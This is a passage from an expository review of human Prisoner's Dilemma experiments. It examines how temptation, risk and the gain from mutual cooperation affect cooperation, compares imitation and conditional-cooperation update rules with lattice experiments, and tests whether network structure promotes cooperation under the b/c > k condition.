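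Gächter and colleagues re-analysed the 73 games in Mengel's data that people played once or with changing partners. Mengel estimated that cooperation is 25.5 percentage points lower when an exploited cooperator loses all of P than when it loses nothing, and that temptation has no measurable effect. But seven of these games are not strict Prisoner's Dilemmas, because P is equal to S (the weak form) or below it. Without them, the effect of this risk shrinks to 14 points. In the 36 games that also satisfy 2R > T + S, it is 4.5 points, with a margin of error of about ±24 points. The remaining games are too few to rule out an effect of risk, but the seven excluded games clearly influence the original result.

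The television game show *Split or Steal* is an example of the weak form, with b = 2. Two finalists share a jackpot if both choose to split it. If only one steals, the stealer takes everything, and if both steal, they get nothing. In an article for the LSE, Mengel cites a study that found "surprisingly high" cooperation on the show, and attributes this to the low risk. But the contestants also choose in front of an audience, unlike anonymous participants.

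Gächter and colleagues ran their own experiments, using only strict dilemmas that satisfy 2R > T + S. In the main games, R was always 500 points, T was 600 or 800, and P was 200 or 400. They set S so that an exploited cooperator lost either 55% or 90% of P, which gave eight games in total. They recruited 162 students and 160 online workers to play all eight without learning any results in between. Another 1,609 online workers played one game each. The table shows how much cooperation changed, in percentage points, averaged over the four pairs of games that differ in only one respect.

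| Change in the game | Students, eight games each | Online workers, eight games each | Online workers, one game each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from exploiting rises from 100 to 300 | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| Loss from being exploited rises from 55% to 90% of P | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Gain from mutual cooperation, R − P, rises from 100 to 300 | +10 | +5 | +8 |

A higher temptation reduced cooperation only among people who had several games to compare. For those who played one game, the margin of error is about 5 points, so an effect of 11 points is very unlikely. Gächter and colleagues suggest that people notice temptation more when it changes from game to game. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020), an earlier version without the single-game experiment, concluded that temptation mattered most. The single-game experiment is more comparable to simulations that plot cooperation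 against temptation, because each simulated population also plays at only one temptation.

Of the three, only the gain from mutual cooperation had a clear effect in both designs. A preliminary experiment, in which 62 people played 15 games, gave the same result. Models that set R to 1 and P to 0 cannot vary this gain separately, because it is their unit of measurement. When P fell from 400 to 200 in the main games, S fell in proportion. Relative to R − P, the gain from exploiting fell to a third of its previous size and the loss from being exploited fell to a sixth, so cooperation became easier along both axes of the payoff plane.

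Four of the eight games have the same normalised temptation, 2, but S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, is about −0.4 or −0.6 in two of them and −2.2 or −3.6 in the other two. Students cooperated on average 37% of the time in the first pair and about 36% in the second. Online workers who played all eight games averaged about 44% in the first pair and about 49% in the second, while those who played only one game averaged 56% and about 49%. The much larger loss from being exploited therefore had no consistent effect on cooperation.

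Rapoport and Chammah's index, (R − P)/(T − S), predicts cooperation better than temptation alone does. The index ranged from 0.13 to 0.59 across the eight games, and cooperation tended to rise with it in all three groups of participants. Over that range, the fitted cooperation rate rises by 14 percentage points. The index still explains only about a quarter of the variation between the 24 average cooperation rates, partly because online workers cooperated more than students did.

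People's expectations were a stronger predictor of their choices. Participants who thought their partner was 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate were 22 to 29 points more likely to cooperate, given the same payoffs. Some may have assumed that others would choose as they did, rather than basing their choice on what they expected. But if people do cooperate because they expect cooperation, they may also respond to what their neighbours did in the last round. Most update rules in models ignore those actions unless they affect someone's score.

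### Copying and spontaneous change

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) designed an experiment to measure update rules directly. They divided 400 students into 25 groups of 16, and each group played 25 rounds on a four-by-four lattice with opposite edges joined. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0 euros, which make a donation game with a benefit three times the cost. Each student chose one action for all four neighbours, then saw the neighbours' choices and total payoffs. Students in 15 of the groups kept the same neighbours throughout, while those in the other 10 got new positions every round.

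At first, 62% of choices agreed with imitate-the-best and 38% were exceptions. The share of exceptions fell by about 4% per round, to about 15% by the end. These figures overstate how common imitation was, because a random choice between two options agrees with the rule half the time. In their simulations, Traulsen and colleagues therefore made random choices twice as frequent as the exceptions. On that assumption, students chose at random about 76% of the time at first and 30% in the last round.

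The clearest evidence of spontaneous change comes from players whose four neighbours had all made the same choice as they had, leaving them nobody different to copy. Cooperators in this position switched to defection 28% of the time, though in only 45 decisions, and defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time, in 1,400 decisions. A random choice between the two options differs from the player's previous choice half the time, so if random choice explains these switches, players must be choosing at random about half the time. In Nowak and May's model at b = 1.85, a 5% chance of a random choice removed nearly all cooperation.

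Payoffs influenced the students' choices. Traulsen and colleagues compared each player with the highest-scoring neighbour who had made the other choice, and fitted the Fermi formula to the results, which gave a selection strength β of 1.2 with payoffs in euros. Under this fit, a player would have a 62% chance of copying a neighbour who earned €0.40 more and a 38% chance of copying one who earned €0.40 less. In a game normalised to R = 1 and P = 0, this corresponds to a noise level K of about 4, compared with values from 0.02 to 0.5 in the simulations by Szabó and Tőke.

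However, a single curve does not fit everyone equally well. Defectors were less willing to change than cooperators at the same payoff difference. Students were also more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had done so, even though defection pays best when all four neighbours cooperate. When all four had cooperated, students still cooperated less than half the time.

### Neighbours' payoffs or neighbours' actions

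A cooperator who defects after having a high-scoring defector as a neighbour may be copying the neighbour's success, or may be reacting to having been exploited, regardless of what the neighbour earned. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* proposes separating such explanations by varying the information that players receive.

*Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) reports an experiment in which 144 participants, in nine groups of 16, played 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma on a four-by-four lattice. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 6, 5, 1 and 0 points. Five groups saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, while four saw only the choices. In both versions, cooperation started at about 50% and dropped to about 30% within ten rounds.

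Individual decisions did differ between the two versions. According to the fitted equation, players who had earned the same as the neighbours they were compared with switched strategy 29% of the time in both. When the neighbours had earned 10 points more, this rose to 35% if players could not see earnings and 44% if they could. Grujić and Lenaerts interpret the extra response as imitation of successful neighbours, though they accept that it could also be an emotional reaction to inequality. Payoffs and switching were still associated when payoffs were hidden, though less strongly, so estimates from players who always saw payoffs, such as that of Traulsen and colleagues, probably overstate how much people copy success.

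The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears, because the analysis treats all 7,200 choices as independent. Players in the same group influence each other, and there were only nine groups. An earlier experiment by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel found no difference between players who saw each neighbour's payoff and players who saw only the average payoff of each strategy. Players in both conditions had some information they could use to imitate others, so the experiment could not show what happens without any.

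Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, re-examined three earlier lattice experiments and found no significant evidence for imitate-the-best or for rules that compare payoffs with one neighbour. All three experiments supported moody conditional cooperation, in which a player's choice depends on how many neighbours cooperated and on the player's own previous choice.

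In Grujić and Lenaerts' data, a player's own last choice also predicted the next one much better than the neighbours' choices did. Players who had just cooperated were 35 percentage points more likely to cooperate than players who had just defected, while each cooperating neighbour added about 3 points. Some of the 35-point gap may come from lasting differences between people, since some cooperate or defect nearly all the time.

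A 2009 experiment in Madrid provides another test of imitate-the-best. According to *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*, 169 students each played with eight neighbours, with T = 10 cents, R = 7 cents, and P = S = 0. The researchers chose this weak form of the dilemma, with b = 10/7 (about 1.43), to make cooperation more likely than in a strict one. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* compares the students with simulations of the same 13-by-13 lattice. Under imitate-the-best, the simulated population always ended with either no cooperation or nearly full cooperation, never the level seen among the students. More than 70% of the students' actions agreed with the rule, but chance alone would produce much of that agreement.

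### Whether networks help

Traulsen and colleagues found no significant difference in cooperation between games with fixed neighbours and games with shuffled ones. About 70% of students cooperated at first in both versions, and the share then tended to fall. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, re-analysed the same data and found that students in both versions also revised their choices in much the same way.

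This result counts against some update rules more than others. On a straight border between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator would earn 0.90 euros and the defector opposite 0.70, so imitate-the-best predicts that cooperators advance. Noisy copying, however, would predict the students' failure to benefit from the lattice. In Hauert and Szabó's simulations of that rule, cooperators on such a lattice survived only when c/(b − c) was below about 0.02, and in the experiment it was 0.5.

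*Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoners Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment with 1,229 people on two much larger networks. One was a lattice in which every player had four neighbours, while in the other the number of neighbours varied widely and averaged about three. Neither network increased cooperation. People were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had just done so, and the researchers concluded that people didn't take their neighbours' payoffs into account.

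Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suggested that most earlier experiments had failed because their payoffs were too unfavourable. They tested the condition b/c > k, which theory gives for large networks with death-birth updating and weak selection. Participants sat on a ring, linked to the nearest one, two or three players on either side, and played a donation game. After every round, they saw all their neighbours' choices and payoffs.

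In Rand and colleagues' first experiment, 109 students in groups of about eight played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and a benefit six times the cost. Cooperation stayed high on fixed networks but declined when the researchers shuffled the players every round. In the second, 1,163 online workers played 15 rounds in groups of about 24. The researchers set the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) and the number of neighbours (k) to 2, 4 or 6, in all nine combinations. Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game when b/c was above k, but kept falling when b/c was equal to k or lower. Clusters of cooperators formed only when b/c was above k, and in those games defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

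Grujić and Lenaerts chose their payoffs to meet the condition b/c > k, with b/c = 5 and k = 4 neighbours, and expected 45% to 60% cooperation. They observed 30% to 40%, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. They concluded that the condition may need revision. But b/c > k applies to large networks. On a lattice of 16 players, the exact condition for death-birth updating is b/c above 7, so the experiment's ratio of 5 was too low and its result does not contradict the exact theory.

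The table compares each experiment's b/c with the exact ratio needed for its number of players and neighbours. For games other than the donation game, it uses the b/c equivalent that Rand and colleagues calculate from all four payoffs.

| Experiment | Payoffs | Players per network | Neighbours | b/c or equivalent | Ratio needed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traulsen and colleagues | P above S | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | No benefit from fixed neighbours |
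| Madrid, 2009 | P equal to S | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | No benefit from fixed neighbours |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | P above S | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Cooperation fell to 30–40% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | Same ratio as in Madrid | About 600 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | No benefit |
| Rand and colleagues, students | P above S | About 8 | 2 | 6 | About 3 | Stable cooperation |
| Rand and colleagues, online | P above S | About 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | Stable cooperation |
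| Rand and colleagues, online | P above S | About 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Stable cooperation |

The lattice of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues is the one clear exception. Rand and colleagues object that each network was run only once. This is a serious limitation because one person's choices can affect everyone else's over time, so a network of 600 people is in some respects a single observation.

Reciprocity could also explain Rand and colleagues' results. A player with two fixed neighbours can reward or punish them in later rounds. This works less well with six neighbours, because the player has to choose one action for all of them. A high b/c also makes continued cooperation more valuable. Reciprocity would therefore favour cooperation at the same combinations of b/c and k as the condition b/c > k, and shuffling neighbours would disrupt it too. Rand and colleagues reply that neighbours also met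 repeatedly in the experiments where cooperation declined. This shows that repetition alone is not enough to sustain cooperation, but it does not show that copying successful neighbours explains the cases where cooperation lasted.

In two of the three online combinations with b/c above k, each player had only two neighbours. In large networks, imitation that includes a player's own score favours cooperation only when b/c > k + 2. Two of the three combinations equal that threshold but don't exceed it, and the reported results combine all three. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people ignore their own payoffs, as death-birth updating assumes, or compare them with their neighbours'.

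### What conditional cooperation does to a network

If people respond to their neighbours' choices instead of their payoffs, a network may have no effect on average cooperation. Suppose that a player cooperates with probability a after defecting and a + m after cooperating, plus n for each cooperating neighbour. If everyone has k neighbours and a share x cooperated last time, the expected share in the next round is

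a + (m + kn)x.

This formula does not depend on how the cooperators are arranged. Each cooperator adds n to the chances of exactly k other players wherever it is, so clusters form without raising the average.

Grujić and Lenaerts estimate a = 0.215, m = 0.352 and n = 0.027 for players who did not see earnings. With four neighbours, cooperation then settles at about 40%. For players who saw earnings, a is about 0.04 lower and cooperation settles at 33%. These levels agree with the experiment partly because the estimates come from the same data, but the arrangement of players would not affect these levels whatever the estimates were.

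Real conditional cooperation may be less simple. For example, people may respond to their neighbours only after cooperating themselves, a pattern called moody conditional cooperation. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, 2012) analyses a population in which most people are moody conditional cooperators and the rest mostly cooperate or mostly defect. The level of cooperation was the same on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

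Other experiments suggest that people react to what their neighbours do. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* reports that both cooperation and defection spread between neighbours when links are mostly fixed, but that only defection spreads when people have more control over their links. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, where people could move around a grid, clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds. The payoffs were 8, 6, 2 and 0, which normalise to the same game that Traulsen and colleagues used.

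A model of people in these experiments would therefore need frequent spontaneous changes, a tendency to repeat one's last choice, a response to neighbours' actions, and a modest response to their payoffs. None of the standard copying rules has all of these. The Fermi rule comes closest among those that compare payoffs, as Grujić and Lenaerts suggest, but at the noise level Traulsen and colleagues fitted, it does little to help cooperators on a lattice. Weak selection may not fit either, since Traulsen and colleagues consider their estimate of β too high to rely on results from that limit.

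### Short runs and small groups

Some of the randomness in people's choices may be temporary. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a comment on the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, argues that exploration may prevent cooperation from developing within the length of an experiment. If random choices kept declining at the rate measured in the first 25 rounds, they would take about 70 rounds to fall from 76% to 5%. But people may never become that consistent, and cooperation did not recover during the 50 rounds of Grujić and Lenaerts' experiment.

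Fifteen rounds are also too few to establish that cooperation is stable. Rand and colleagues found no decline over the last seven rounds of their online games, but they could have missed a slow one. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023) reports an experiment in which cooperation on fixed networks fell from about 70% to 43% over 15 rounds, so a fixed network does not reliably keep cooperation high even for that long.

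Small lattices leave little room for the clusters that models rely on. On a four-by-four lattice, a three-by-three block of cooperators takes up more than half the population, and a player's neighbours and their neighbours include 10 of the other 15 players. Experiments on large networks avoid this problem but are expensive to repeat. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* adds that the number and position of the first cooperators may also affect the outcome, which makes a single run on a large network hard to interpret.

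Repeated runs on a large four-neighbour lattice with b/c = 5 would provide a sharper test. At that ratio, weak selection favours cooperation under death-birth updating, but not under the Fermi rule or imitation that includes a player's own score. Hiding neighbours' payoffs in half the runs would show whether any benefit to cooperation depends on copying successful neighbours, and shuffling the players in some runs would show whether it depends on the network.
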